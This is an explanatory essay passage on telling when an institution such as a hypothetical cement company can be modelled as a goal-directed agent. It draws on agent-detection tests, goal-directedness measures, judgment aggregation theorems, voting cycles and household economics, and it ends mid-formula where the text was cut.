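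Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with quantum physics. Simulations based on its equations may work for small systems, but for large molecules a system with limited resources cannot use them to make accurate predictions. It will come to use the approximations of chemistry instead, which are less general but feasible to compute. For large biological systems, it will use the concepts of biology rather than those of chemistry for the same reason. They conclude that the choice of theory should depend on context, since an approximate theory may be valid only within its own domain.

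Firms might relate to people as chemistry relates to quantum physics, although this extends the original argument, whose examples here come from the natural sciences. One point in favour of the analogy is that fifty employees who can each support or oppose a price rise have 2⁵⁰ possible combinations of positions, or about 10¹⁵, whereas a company treated as one actor has two possible positions. The number of combinations is a problem only if the employees influence one another. When they are independent, as in the model with fifty separate rates, the sum over all combinations splits into fifty easy sums.

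The comparison is weaker in other respects. Chemists can check their approximations against quantum calculations for small molecules to learn where they fail. Nobody can derive a cement company's behaviour from a comparably exact theory of its employees, so an analyst who replaces the employees with one variable cannot calculate the size of the error. Companies also differ in which members determine their behaviour. If Norvane's chief executive sets prices alone, a member model needs only one person and may take as little computation as a model of the company.

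Saving computation doesn't favour modelling the institution as an agent in particular, either. A model of a routine in which the pricing office adds the rise in fuel costs to the price list needs one line of arithmetic, while a model of a company with beliefs and goals has to calculate which price best serves those goals. Any advantage that depends on saving computation may also shrink as computers improve. In List's terms, such an advantage would make the institutional variable convenient but not indispensable.

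### When the shared variable belongs to something else

A shared rate among Norvane's employees may have nothing to do with Norvane in particular. If fuel costs have risen for every cement company, people throughout the industry will blame fuel. *A Robust Natural Latent over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural* gives the example of many firms' share prices, which have a variable in common that describes the market. Someone who has estimated market conditions from half of the firms in an index learns little more about one firm's share price from another's.

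An analyst can check for this by adding a rival company. Suppose that fifty people at the rival also make 200 statements and blame fuel costs in 180 of them. Encoding all 400 statements takes about 192 bits with a single rate for both companies and about 196 with a rate for each company, so the data slightly favour an explanation that doesn't distinguish Norvane from its rival. If the rival's people blame fuel costs in only 100 of their statements, the single rate takes about 356 bits and the two company rates about 302, so the analyst has good reason to give Norvane its own variable. A difference between companies can still have a local cause, for example if Norvane's plants all burn a fuel that the rival's do not.

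If one press officer rewrites all 200 statements before publication, they carry fifty names but reflect one person's choices. A model with a single rate for the press officer would also take 98 bits, because it is mathematically the same model with a different label. The calculation can therefore show that one rate is enough, but not whose rate it is. Documents the press officer did not edit, such as court testimony or internal emails, would be better evidence. If the employees still agreed in those, the press officer could not be the whole explanation.

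Different latent structures can also fit the same data about equally well. For the divided company, the analyst could assume two camps, each with its own rate, and infer who belongs to which. With uniform priors on the two rates and on the size of the camps, encoding the data this way takes about 65 bits, compared with at most 63 for the hierarchical model. Different priors could easily reverse the order. Yet an analyst who believes in two camps might look for a union or a faction of managers, whereas the hierarchical model describes only fifty people with firm opinions.

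*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* contains a more extreme case. Two people consider two strings of a million bits each. One is almost certain that the second string is a copy of the first, and the other is almost certain that the strings are unrelated, but each gives the opposite view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. The natural latent is the entire million-bit string for the first person and empty for the second, who thinks the strings have nothing in common. About 50 bits of evidence would move either person to the other's view. Two analysts could differ in a similar way if one thought Norvane's press office wrote everything and the other thought the employees wrote independently. A single leaked memo might then change which variables an analyst needed.

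Fit alone cannot resolve such cases. In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) start from a known result that, without further assumptions, other latent variables can fit the observations just as well as the true ones. They show how a preference for simple functions can help. They measure a function's complexity by its degree, roughly the largest number of inputs it multiplies together. For a single prediction task, going through latent variables is never simpler than solving the task directly. Across many tasks, a shared set of latent variables is simpler overall if the savings on the separate tasks add up to more than d², where d is the number of latent variables, each with two possible values.

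By this reasoning, a system that predicts only Norvane's public statements has little need for a broader account of the company, but one that must also predict its prices, lawsuits and plant closures benefits more from variables that help with all these tasks. The theorem concerns an idealised learner, though, and does not show whether the shared variables would represent the company, its chief executive or the cement industry.

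### A policy or a style guide

An analyst who labels a variable "Norvane's policy" may start to treat it as something that Norvane has. The statistician Brian Everitt made a similar complaint about factor analysis, a method for finding latent variables behind correlated measurements. In a 1984 passage that *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes, he objected that investigators name their factors and then imply that these have "a reality of their own". He still thought latent variables could be extremely helpful to a scientist who had a theory about what they stood for.

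For Norvane, the shared variable might represent only a style guide. If the communications department told every spokesperson to attribute price rises to fuel costs, and most of them usually remembered, this could produce exactly the record in the first example. The shared rate would save the same 55 bits and would meet the conditions for a natural latent about as well as a real pricing policy would. It could also stay the same if all fifty spokespeople were replaced, provided the new ones received the same guide.

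An analyst would still learn almost nothing from the guide about how Norvane sets its prices. To attribute a goal to the company, the analyst would need evidence of what it does when circumstances change, and the 200 statements contain none.

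## Telling an institution's goals from its habits

A shared rate for Norvane's employees predicts that they will keep saying what they have said before, while a goal predicts actions nobody at the company has taken yet. If Norvane wants low costs, a coal tax gives it a reason to switch to gas, and a subsidy for closing old kilns gives it a reason to close one, even if it has burned coal in the same six kilns for thirty years. The analyst gets these predictions by combining the goal with Norvane's beliefs and options. If burning coal is only a habit, the tax will raise Norvane's costs and change little else, at least for a while.

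While coal stays cheap, the goal and the habit predict the same behavior. They are easiest to tell apart when circumstances change often and in both directions.

### A threshold that moves six times

Suppose cement plants above a certain annual output must meet a stricter dust limit, and meeting it is expensive. The government moves this threshold six times over twelve years, sometimes up and sometimes down. After each move, an analyst checks whether Norvane has changed its output to stay just below the new threshold.

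She compares two hypotheses. On the goal hypothesis, Norvane wants to avoid the cost of the stricter limit. It adjusts with a probability of 0.8 each time, since it sometimes has orders that it cannot turn down. On the habit hypothesis, Norvane bases each year's output on the previous year's, and has a 0.1 chance of landing just below the new threshold by luck. If it adjusts five times out of six, the probabilities of the record are:

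Goal: 0.8⁵ × 0.2 = 0.065536

Habit: 0.1⁵ × 0.9 = 0.000009

The record is about 7,300 times as likely under the goal as under the habit. If Norvane adjusts only once, the probabilities are 0.8 × 0.2⁵ = 0.000256 under the goal and 0.1 × 0.9⁵ = 0.059 under the habit, so the record is about 230 times as likely under the habit. Each adjustment multiplies the odds of the goal by 8, and each failure to adjust divides them by 4.5.

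The posterior also depends on the prior. In the last column of the table, we assume that the goal takes ten more bits to state than the habit, as the profit hypothesis did in the earlier example.

| Adjustments out of six | Odds from the record | Probability of the goal, equal priors | Probability of the goal, ten extra bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 to 1 for habit | 0.4% | below 0.01% |
| 2 | 6.4 to 1 for habit | 14% | 0.02% |
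| 3 | 5.6 to 1 for goal | 85% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 200 to 1 for goal | 99.5% | 16% |
| 5 | 7,300 to 1 for goal | 99.99% | 88% |
| 6 | 262,000 to 1 for goal | over 99.99% | 99.6% |

The prior matters most in the middle rows. With four adjustments, one analyst can be nearly certain of the goal while another, reasoning just as correctly from a different prior, still thinks it improbable.

The calculation assumes the six responses are independent given the hypothesis. If three of the moves were announced together in one law and Norvane answered all three with a single plan, those three responses should count as one, and the odds fall from 7,300 to 1 to about 114 to 1.

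The habit hypothesis is also rather crude. Norvane's planning manual might tell the planner to set output 2 per cent below the current threshold. A planner who followed it without thinking about costs would adjust output as reliably as a company that wanted to avoid those costs, so six moves of the threshold could not distinguish the two.

### Agents and devices

The comparison above is a small version of a test that Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) proposed in *Agents and Devices*. A device, in their terms, is a system that an observer describes directly by how it maps inputs to outputs. An agent is a system that the observer describes by what it is trying to achieve. The observer needs a record of the system's inputs and outputs, a set of possible devices, a set of possible goals, and a model of the environment for working out which actions would serve each goal. The result is a probability:

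P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the outputs averaged over all the goals, and M_d is the same average over all the devices. The formula gives agents and devices equal priors. Within each group, the ideal version uses the same kind of simplicity prior as Scientist AI. Each agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and makes a mistake, taking some other action, with probability ε. The calculation can average over every value of ε.

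Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. The devices reacted only to the last move and the contents of the cell ahead, which still allows over 10¹⁴ different deterministic devices. The method classified triangles that ran in circles or followed the walls as devices. It classified one that went straight to a balloon as an agent, with odds of about 940 to 1. Another took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, and the odds for an agent were even higher, at nearly 100,000 to 1, because a simple device would hardly ever have reached it.

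In one trajectory, the triangle headed for one balloon but switched to another before arriving. A model in which the agent keeps the same goal throughout explained this path worse than the devices did, while a model that allowed occasional changes of goal explained it much better. Similarly, an analyst who assumes that a company kept one goal for thirty years could mistake a change of strategy for the absence of a strategy.

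The test compares the lengths of descriptions, so it can class a purely reactive system as an agent. Orseau and colleagues mention the policy network of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. The network reacts to each position without searching ahead, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally short. Norvane's manual is borderline in the same way. If the company had hundreds of unrelated rules that all happened to reduce its costs, the goal would be the shorter description, even if nobody at Norvane pursued it when acting.

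How the analyst treats mistakes can also change the answer. If the analyst averages over every chance of adjusting from 0 to 1, instead of fixing it at 0.8, five adjustments still decisively favour the goal, by about 2,600 to 1. But one adjustment favours the habit by only 2.5 to 1 instead of 230 to 1, because the goal hypothesis now includes companies that nearly always fail to do what they want.

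### Changing the consequences of an action

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects to any test that considers only what a system actually does, including the one by Orseau and colleagues. Its example is a rock that blocks a pipe because it is exactly the right size, not because it is trying to. The paper adds that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, the description of what it does is already so short that mentioning a goal can't shorten it. An institution's response to a threshold is close to this case when the only options are to adjust or not.

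"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas a rock blocking a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe got wider. Real firms can fall short of this definition. Many retail chains, for example, charge nearly the same price in very different towns.

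The inputs here are experiments. For each variable in the model, such as output, dust costs or profit, there is a mechanism, which is the way that the variable depends on others. The mechanism of a decision is the decision rule. The experimenter holds everything else fixed, sets one mechanism c to two different values, and looks for a difference:

P(decision rule | do(c = c₁)) ≠ P(decision rule | do(c = c₂))

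The "do" means that the experimenter sets the value rather than just observing it. Two further checks separate ends from means. If the system values an outcome for its own sake, its decision rule still responds to changes in that outcome after the experimenter has cut off the outcome's further effects. The response should also disappear when the decision no longer affects anything. The algorithm outputs a diagram that marks which variables are decisions, which are goals, and which agent each belongs to.

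In their simplest example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the experimenter reduces this to 0.1 and gives the mouse time to learn, the mouse starts choosing left. If getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to changes in how slippery the ice is, so its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese.

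The same reasoning can show whether Norvane is pursuing a goal or following its manual. Suppose the government starts paying for dust filters, so that crossing the threshold costs Norvane nothing. A company that held its output down to avoid the cost no longer has a reason to, but a planner following the manual will still aim 2 per cent below the threshold. The analyst learns more from this change than from another six moves of the threshold, because it removes the reason for limiting output while leaving the manual's instruction in place.

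How long she waits also matters. Kenton and colleagues point out that a thermostat does not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. By their definition, the thermostat is an agent only when considered together with the process that created it. If Norvane's board reviews the manual every five years and removes rules that no longer save money, the planning office behaves like a device from month to month, but the office and the board together behave like an agent over a decade.

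The proof that the algorithm finds the right diagram requires strong assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every experiment and that the experimenter can set any mechanism at will. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists similar conditions for identifying a goal from behaviour even in principle, including full observability and the freedom to design new environments for the agent. Nobody can experiment on a cement company this freely, so an analyst mostly has to wait for governments and markets to change something. The analyst then has to check that the company knew about the change, because ignoring a change it hadn't heard of reveals nothing about its goals.

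The choice of variables also affects the diagram. If a model leaves out what an agent ultimately values, the algorithm marks whatever leads directly to it as the goal. If the model omits profit, for example, Norvane may seem to care about dust costs for their own sake.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The observer needs the system's behaviour, a model or simulator of its environment, and a candidate utility function U, which assigns a value to each outcome. For a single decision with n options, the method predicts that the system chooses option d with probability

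π_β(d) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of d)

where β measures how reliably the system serves the goal. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best option becomes certain. Among all ways of choosing that achieve a given expected utility, this one is the most random, so it assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. The score is

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(d) − log(1/n)]

which is how much better the goal predicts the actual choices than random guessing does. With several decisions, the method sums over them. A mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 scores 0.19, using natural logarithms, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two options. Doubling all the utilities makes no difference to the score, which is sensible, as the units of utility are arbitrary.

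If Norvane adjusts five times out of six, its MEG score for avoiding dust costs is 0.24 per decision, which gives odds of only about 4 to 1 over six decisions. The odds found earlier were 7,300 to 1 because they compared the goal with the habit hypothesis, which makes adjustments rare, whereas MEG compares it with a coin toss, which would produce an adjustment half the time.

Norvane would also score 0.24 if it adjusted only once out of six. MacDermott and colleagues count a system that consistently does badly by a utility function as no less goal-directed than one that consistently does well, because neither result is likely to be an accident. They note that giving worse-than-random behaviour a negative score would fix this. The fix seems essential for institutions, because otherwise a company that ignores the threshold out of habit would look like one determined to pay for filters.

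Their more useful experimental finding is that success at an easy goal is weak evidence of trying to achieve it. An agent in a windy grid had to reach a goal region without going over a cliff. The best policy scored 37.8 for the true goal when the region was one square long, 16.8 when it was three squares long, and slightly higher, 18.9, when it was four. By the same logic, a company that stays solvent through a boom gives little evidence that it aims at solvency.

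MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score applies only to the conditions under which it was measured, and that a low score may just mean the observer chose the wrong variables. They also cannot compute it from observations alone, because the method requires trying other policies in the same environment. This is easy for the threshold, because the analyst knows what the alternative would have cost. For a merger or a war, she would need a model of what else could have happened, and the score would be no better than that model.

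In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that behaviour can in general settle what a system's goal is, such as whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. They also object that methods for scoring goal-directedness model a single agent in an environment that does not react, and that including other agents who respond to one another quickly makes the calculation intractable. They conclude that a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

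Their second objection applies especially to companies, whose rivals respond to almost everything they do. The first matters less here. Norvane may want to avoid dust costs, inspections, or any dealings with the ministry, and an analyst can't tell which from the six moves. But all three goals predict different behavior than the habit does, and the analyst can tell them apart later if the ministry starts inspecting small plants. A forecaster also mostly needs a measure of fit.

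### Whether everything maximises something

An old objection to all such tests is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. If Norvane adjusted to every move except the fourth, then it acted perfectly for a company whose goal was to adjust to every move except the fourth. By the same reasoning, the rock could be said to have the goal of lying in a pipe.

One reply is to compare description lengths. A utility function made to fit Norvane's record has to list its six responses at one bit each, or 6 bits. The ordinary goal, with its 0.8 chance of adjusting, encodes the same responses in about 4 bits, a small saving that the bits needed to state the goal could cancel. But that statement doesn't get longer as observations accumulate, so the saving can outgrow it. If the threshold moves sixty times and Norvane adjusts to fifty of the moves, the fitted function takes 60 bits to list the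 responses, and the ordinary goal encodes them in about 39.

This reply requires care in setting the penalties for each side. Orseau and colleagues notice that if their method penalizes devices for computing time but doesn't penalize agents for planning, almost everything may look like an agent. They suggest doubling the penalty on the length of the goal to compensate.

Out-of-sample prediction is a stronger reply, since it depends much less on the choice of language. The made-to-measure function implies nothing about the seventh move, so it gives another adjustment a 50 per cent chance, while the ordinary goal gives it 80 per cent. The ordinary goal also predicts things that are not in the record, such as Norvane lobbying for a higher threshold or splitting a large plant into two legal entities.

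MacDermott and colleagues block the trick differently, by defining utility over outcomes and excluding the system's own actions. Without that restriction, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so they say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be pointless. The same caution applies to press releases, because a company that always issues the same denial would score as extremely goal-directed towards issuing denials.

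### Managers with bonuses

Suppose Norvane passes all three tests. It adjusts to the threshold, stops when the government pays for the filters, and scores well for profit. The managers who plan its output may still be the only ones with a goal. If their bonuses depend on profit, they have their own reason to do everything the company has done, and a member model fits as well as the unitary-actor model.

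A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues makes the problem worse. It applies when decisions affect one variable only through another, as when output affects the managers' bonuses only through the company's profit. If the observer considers every possible utility function over each variable, the decisions always score at least as high for profit as for bonuses. An analyst who picked the goal with the higher score would therefore never pick bonuses, even if they were all that anyone at Norvane cared about.

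Kenton and colleagues report a related failure in their own algorithm, which assigns all of a human's and a robot's decisions to a single agent when the two share one utility function. The algorithm could likewise treat five managers whose bonuses depend on the same figure as one agent, and an analyst might then call that agent Norvane. But a single agent is sometimes a correct answer. Kenton and colleagues also analyse a learning system in which one part chooses actions and another estimates their rewards. They find two agents in a detailed diagram of the system and one in a coarser diagram, and regard both as accurate.

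Distinguishing the company from its managers requires a change to the rewards of one but not the other. The table gives the predictions for two such changes, assuming the threshold moves again after each.

| Explanation of the adjustments | A law bans managers' bonuses | The government refunds dust costs to the company, but bonuses ignore the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Norvane wants to avoid the cost | Continue | Stop |
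| Managers want their bonuses | Stop | Continue |
| The planner follows the manual | Continue | Continue |

The law does not change the company's costs, and the refund does not change the managers' pay. Neither is conclusive alone, since the top and bottom rows differ only in the second column. The results also take time to become clear, because a board that wants to avoid dust costs may have introduced the bonuses for that purpose. Adjustments would then stop when the law took effect and resume once the board had found another method, such as a direct order. If they resumed after a few months, that would be evidence for a goal that does not depend on the managers' pay.

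*Incentives for Managers and Inequality among Workers* (2007), by the economists Oriana Bandiera, Iwan Barankay and Imran Rasul, reports a real experiment of this kind on a British fruit farm. The managers who supervised the pickers earned fixed wages until partway through the season, when the farm added a bonus based on the pickers' average productivity. The pickers' own pay scheme did not change. Average productivity rose by about 21 per cent, and the gap between fast and slow pickers widened. The managers gave more attention to the most able pickers and were less likely to select the slowest for work.

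The farm had the same reasons to want fruit picked quickly before and after the change in managers' pay. A unitary-actor model that gave the farm only the goal of profit and assumed it pursued that goal equally well throughout would not have predicted the increase. A member model that included the managers' pay would have predicted at least its direction. But the farm's owners also had to agree to the bonus, and their wish for more profit is a natural explanation of why they did. The experiment is therefore good evidence that managers' goals determined what happened in the fields, but it provides little evidence about who or what decided how to pay them.

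### Pettit's criteria for a group agent

The philosopher Philip Pettit, List's co-author on group agency, doubts that evidence about thresholds and costs could ever be enough. His 2014 chapter *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* distinguishes evidence of how a system interacts with the impersonal environment from evidence of how it interacts with other persons. Both can help show that a human being is an agent, but he argues that, in practice, only interaction with others can establish that a group is one. The groups people recognise as agents, he notes, can all make contracts and commitments.

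Pettit (2023) later distinguished five elements of group agency. The first, purposive flexibility, is closest to the formal tests because it concerns acting to bring about goals. The second is individual acquiescence, which at Norvane would mean that employees go along with acting for the company. The others are authorising a voice, which requires Norvane's members to accept that somebody speaks for the company; constructing a voice, which requires a way to work out what that voice will say; and having a capacity for commitment, which requires that the company can bind itself by what the voice says.

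These criteria and the formal tests give different answers for the cement industry as a whole. Suppose forty small firms each adjust their output whenever the threshold moves. The industry's average output per plant then follows the threshold closely, but stops following it when the government pays for filters. An analyst who treated this average as one system's decision could get high odds for a goal and a good score. But nobody can sign a contract with the forty firms as a body, or complain that they have broken their word. On Pettit's criteria, they are a mere collection until they form something like a trade association with the power to commit them.

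However, the ability to sign contracts is not enough reason for a forecaster to treat an institution as having goals of its own. A shell company with one owner and no staff can sign contracts, but the owner's goals explain everything it does. Pettit is interested in which groups others can deal with as they deal with persons, as well as in which variables improve a forecast.

The two approaches work best together when the analyst tests a commitment in changed circumstances. Suppose Norvane has promised a town that it will keep a plant open until 2030, and demand for cement then collapses. If Norvane keeps the plant open even though its managers would earn more by closing it, their bonuses cannot explain the decision. Norvane may only fear a lawsuit, but it would still be responding to a consequence for the company. To rule out inertia, the analyst would check whether Norvane has closed other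 plants that it had not promised to keep open.

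## How decision rules turn members' views into an institution's position

Suppose Norvane breaks its promise and closes the plant in 2028, and the town sues. Under the law, Norvane is liable if it had a binding contract with the town and its conduct breached that contract, and not otherwise. Three judges hear the case:

| | Binding contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
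| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge applies the law correctly, but the three majority views together contradict it. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, take this pattern from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager and call the general problem the discursive dilemma.

The court needs a decision rule to reach a verdict. Under a conclusion-based rule, the judges vote only on liability, and Norvane wins by two votes to one. Under a premise-based rule, they vote separately on the contract and the breach, then apply the law to the results. The town wins, although two of the three judges think Norvane is not liable.

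A premise-based rule can even commit a group to something none of its members wants. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise has two votes out of three, so under a premise-based rule the group approves it.

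If three judges each accept each premise independently with a probability of 1/2, the two rules give different verdicts in about 9 per cent of cases. With nine judges and a probability of 0.7, the figure is about 34 per cent. Judges who hear the same evidence tend to agree with each other, which would lower both figures.

### Why no voting rule avoids the problem entirely

List and Pettit ask whether a rule other than majority voting could always produce a rational set of group judgements. By rational they mean complete, consistent and deductively closed. A complete set includes every proposition under discussion or its negation, a consistent set never includes both, and a deductively closed set includes everything under discussion that follows from its contents. They also require three things of the rule:

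- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of members' judgements, as long as each member's own set is rational.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if members exchange their sets of judgements.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

They prove that no rule satisfies all of these requirements when a group of two or more members judges the propositions P, Q, "P and Q", and "not (P and Q)".

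Most of the proof can be given using the judges' votes. Let P be "there was a contract" and Q be "there was a breach". Two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both P and Q". Anonymity and systematicity together imply that the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on how many judges accept it, so the group must accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it has rejected "not both P and Q", so completeness requires it to accept "P and Q". That implies P, which it has rejected.

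For a larger odd number of judges, one can add pairs in which one judge accepts both premises and the other rejects both, which keeps support for the three propositions equal. For an even number, it is enough that half the judges accept "P and Q" and half accept its negation, since the group must then accept both or neither.

This proof does not depend on majority voting, so rules that require two-thirds or unanimous support cannot satisfy all the requirements either. List and Pettit concede that systematicity is a demanding condition. The premise-based rule violates it by treating liability differently from the premises. But abandoning issue-by-issue voting does not remove every difficulty. Douven and Romeijn's *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox* proves a related theorem, under different restrictions on the agenda and on members' opinions, for a larger class of rules in which votes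 on separate propositions need not be independent.

Real institutions do reach positions, so they must give something up. What they give up determines what a forecaster needs to know:

| Requirement relaxed | How the institution reaches a position | What a forecaster needs |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Members' views line up on one scale, and they vote by majority | The views of the member in the middle |
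| Anonymity | One person decides | That person's views |
| Systematicity | Members vote on the premises, and logic settles the rest | The votes on the premises, and which questions count as premises |
| Completeness | The institution takes a position only with special support, such as unanimity | Which propositions have that support |

In the first row, the members can be ordered from left to right so that, for any proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents are on the other. If the number of members is odd, the majority agrees with the middle member on every proposition, so a model of that member is enough to predict the group's positions.

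The last row does not always require unanimity. If a group votes on k propositions, accepting only those with more than (k − 1)/k of the votes guarantees consistency. For the contract, the breach and liability, k is 3, so a court of nine would need at least seven votes for each. Fewer than a third of the judges then reject each accepted proposition, so at least one judge accepts them all, and that judge's views are consistent. Under this rule, however, the court may often take no position.

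### Cycles and the intent of Congress

A similar problem arises when members rank options. Suppose Norvane needs cash and its three directors rank three ways to get it:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Raise prices | Close a plant | Borrow |
| Director 2 | Close a plant | Borrow | Raise prices |
| Director 3 | Borrow | Raise prices | Close a plant |

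On a board of three, two directors prefer raising prices to closing a plant, two prefer closing a plant to borrowing, and two prefer borrowing to raising prices. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so the board has no favourite, although each director has one. Averaging the directors' rankings doesn't produce a favourite either, because all three options have the same average rank.

The board can still decide if it votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third. If the directors vote honestly, whichever option comes last wins, so the person who sets the agenda chooses the outcome. The result can change if directors look ahead. Suppose the first vote is between raising prices and closing a plant, with borrowing last. Director 1 sees that raising prices would lose to borrowing, so she votes to close a plant, which then beats borrowing.

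The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a general theorem about combining rankings. List and Pettit compare it with their own theorem in a companion paper, also called *Aggregating sets of judgments*, and find that the two theorems are related but that neither is a trivial corollary of the other.

In 1992, the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued that Congress is a "they", not an "it". If a majority would have preferred some other bill to the one that passed, the law's content depended partly on the order of votes and who controlled the agenda. There may be no single thing that "Congress" wanted, and Shepsle concluded that legislative intent is an oxymoron.

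Scepticism of this kind is common in American legal thought. Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, finds that several rival schools of interpretation agree that Congress has no subjective intention about most of the difficult questions that reach the courts. These schools include one that interprets laws according to their purposes.

*Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy* rejects what it calls "cheap intent skepticism". It holds that groups like Congress act and decide, and that searching for their intent means working out what those decisions mean, using evidence of the legislative context rather than imagined minds. *A Decision Theory of Statutory Interpretation* recommends learning Congress's own rules before reading legislative history, and giving later decisions about a bill's text priority over earlier ones. A speech in favour of a clause would therefore count for little if Congress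 later removed the clause.

Shepsle's argument shows only that a legislature's preferences can be undefined. If three voters rank three options at random, a cycle appears one time in 18, and it never appears if they all judge the options by their distance from an ideal point on a single scale. The text of a law is also definite, however it was produced. Someone forecasting whether a bill will pass can therefore work with members, rules and an agenda, and leave out congressional intent. It is harder to say how Congress would have answered a question it never considered, because the answer may depend on an agenda that nobody set.

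### What an average leaves out

A forecaster cannot always predict an institution's position from a single number for its members' opinions, such as the shared rate for Norvane's spokespeople. In the town's lawsuit, one of the three judges thinks Norvane is liable. The share would be the same in a case where one judge accepted both premises and the other two rejected both. But under a premise-based rule, Norvane would lose the first case and win the second, so no formula based only on the share of judges who favour liability can predict both verdicts.

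Averages for each premise would be enough here, but only for an analyst who knows that the court votes on premises. A member model that includes the decision rule gets both cases right, but for a court of nine and two premises it needs 18 opinions instead of one share. The rule may also be hard to learn from verdicts, since only cases in which the two rules disagree are evidence of which one the court uses. If they disagree in 3 cases out of 32, an analyst would wait about eleven cases on average for the first such case. Reading the court's rules of procedure, if it publishes them, is much easier.

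### Committees in which everyone has a veto

A committee that acts only by unanimous agreement can have gaps in its preferences. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* gives the example of a two-member committee ordering pizza. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, but both would exchange plain cheese for either topping. Once they have one of the toppings, the member who prefers it vetoes a swap to the other, so the committee keeps whichever it has.

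Wentworth argued that any preferences over a finite number of options, if they contain no cycles, can be represented by a committee in which each member maximises a utility function and any member can veto a change. He also applied the idea to financial markets. The assets that a market's traders will hold in total depend on how wealth is divided among them, and they will not spontaneously redistribute it. Two markets with the same traders and prices can therefore behave differently because of their histories.

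One reader objected that the argument depended mostly on the veto, and Wentworth largely agreed. If one member could overrule the other, the same two people might have complete preferences as a group.

Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth withdrew his claim that such gaps are harmless. The new example has two members, David and John, with these utilities:

| Pizza | David | John |
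|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with each. John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. They may therefore be left with mushroom, even though those two swaps would have given them pepperoni. No utility function fits their joint choices, because treating anchovy as equal to both other pizzas would make mushroom equal to pepperoni.

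John and David can do better by giving up vetoes in advance. Suppose they expect 20 chances to swap a mushroom pizza for anchovy and 40 to swap anchovy for pepperoni. John agrees never to veto the first swap, and a coin toss decides whether David gives up his veto on the second. On average, 20 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 20 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. The expected number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, and each member gains 20 units of utility.

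The post concludes that members have an incentive to keep making such contracts until the committee acts like a single utility maximiser. It also lists reasons they might not, including different beliefs about which offers will come and a breakdown in bargaining. The result also requires that members can bind themselves, and assumes that without a contract they veto every swap that makes them immediately worse off. A committee could avoid some losses without a contract if its members accepted being temporarily worse off.

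Coalition governments face a similar choice. Two parties that can each block the other's plans may leave existing policy alone for years, even when a package of changes would please both. If they sign a coalition agreement and keep to it, a forecaster can model them as one government with a shared programme. If they distrust each other too much to sign, the forecaster has to model them as two parties with vetoes and start from existing policy.

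### A test using household budgets

Outsiders often see what a group does but not its members' opinions or its decision rule. Economists have this problem with households, since a survey may record what a couple buys but not who wanted it. They had usually treated the household as one consumer. Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, worked out how a couple's purchases should differ from a single person's.

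Their test concerns responses to prices. When coffee becomes more expensive, a household may buy less wine simply because it is poorer. To remove this effect, economists calculate what the household would buy if it received just enough extra money to afford its old purchases. The Slutsky matrix is the table of these compensated responses. Its entry for goods i and j is

Sᵢⱼ = ∂qᵢ/∂pⱼ + qⱼ × ∂qᵢ/∂m

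where qᵢ is the quantity of good i, pⱼ is the price of good j, and m is total spending. For one person who maximises a utility function within a budget, the matrix is symmetric, so Sᵢⱼ = Sⱼᵢ. A small rise in the price of coffee then changes the amount of wine bought by as much as an equal rise in the price of wine changes the amount of coffee bought.

For couples, Browning and Chiappori assume only that decisions are efficient, meaning that no other affordable choice would make one partner better off without making the other worse off. Such a couple acts as if it maximised a weighted sum of the partners' utilities. Prices can change the weights, for example by affecting how well each partner could live alone. This adds a term to each response:

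Sᵢⱼ = symmetric part + aᵢ × bⱼ

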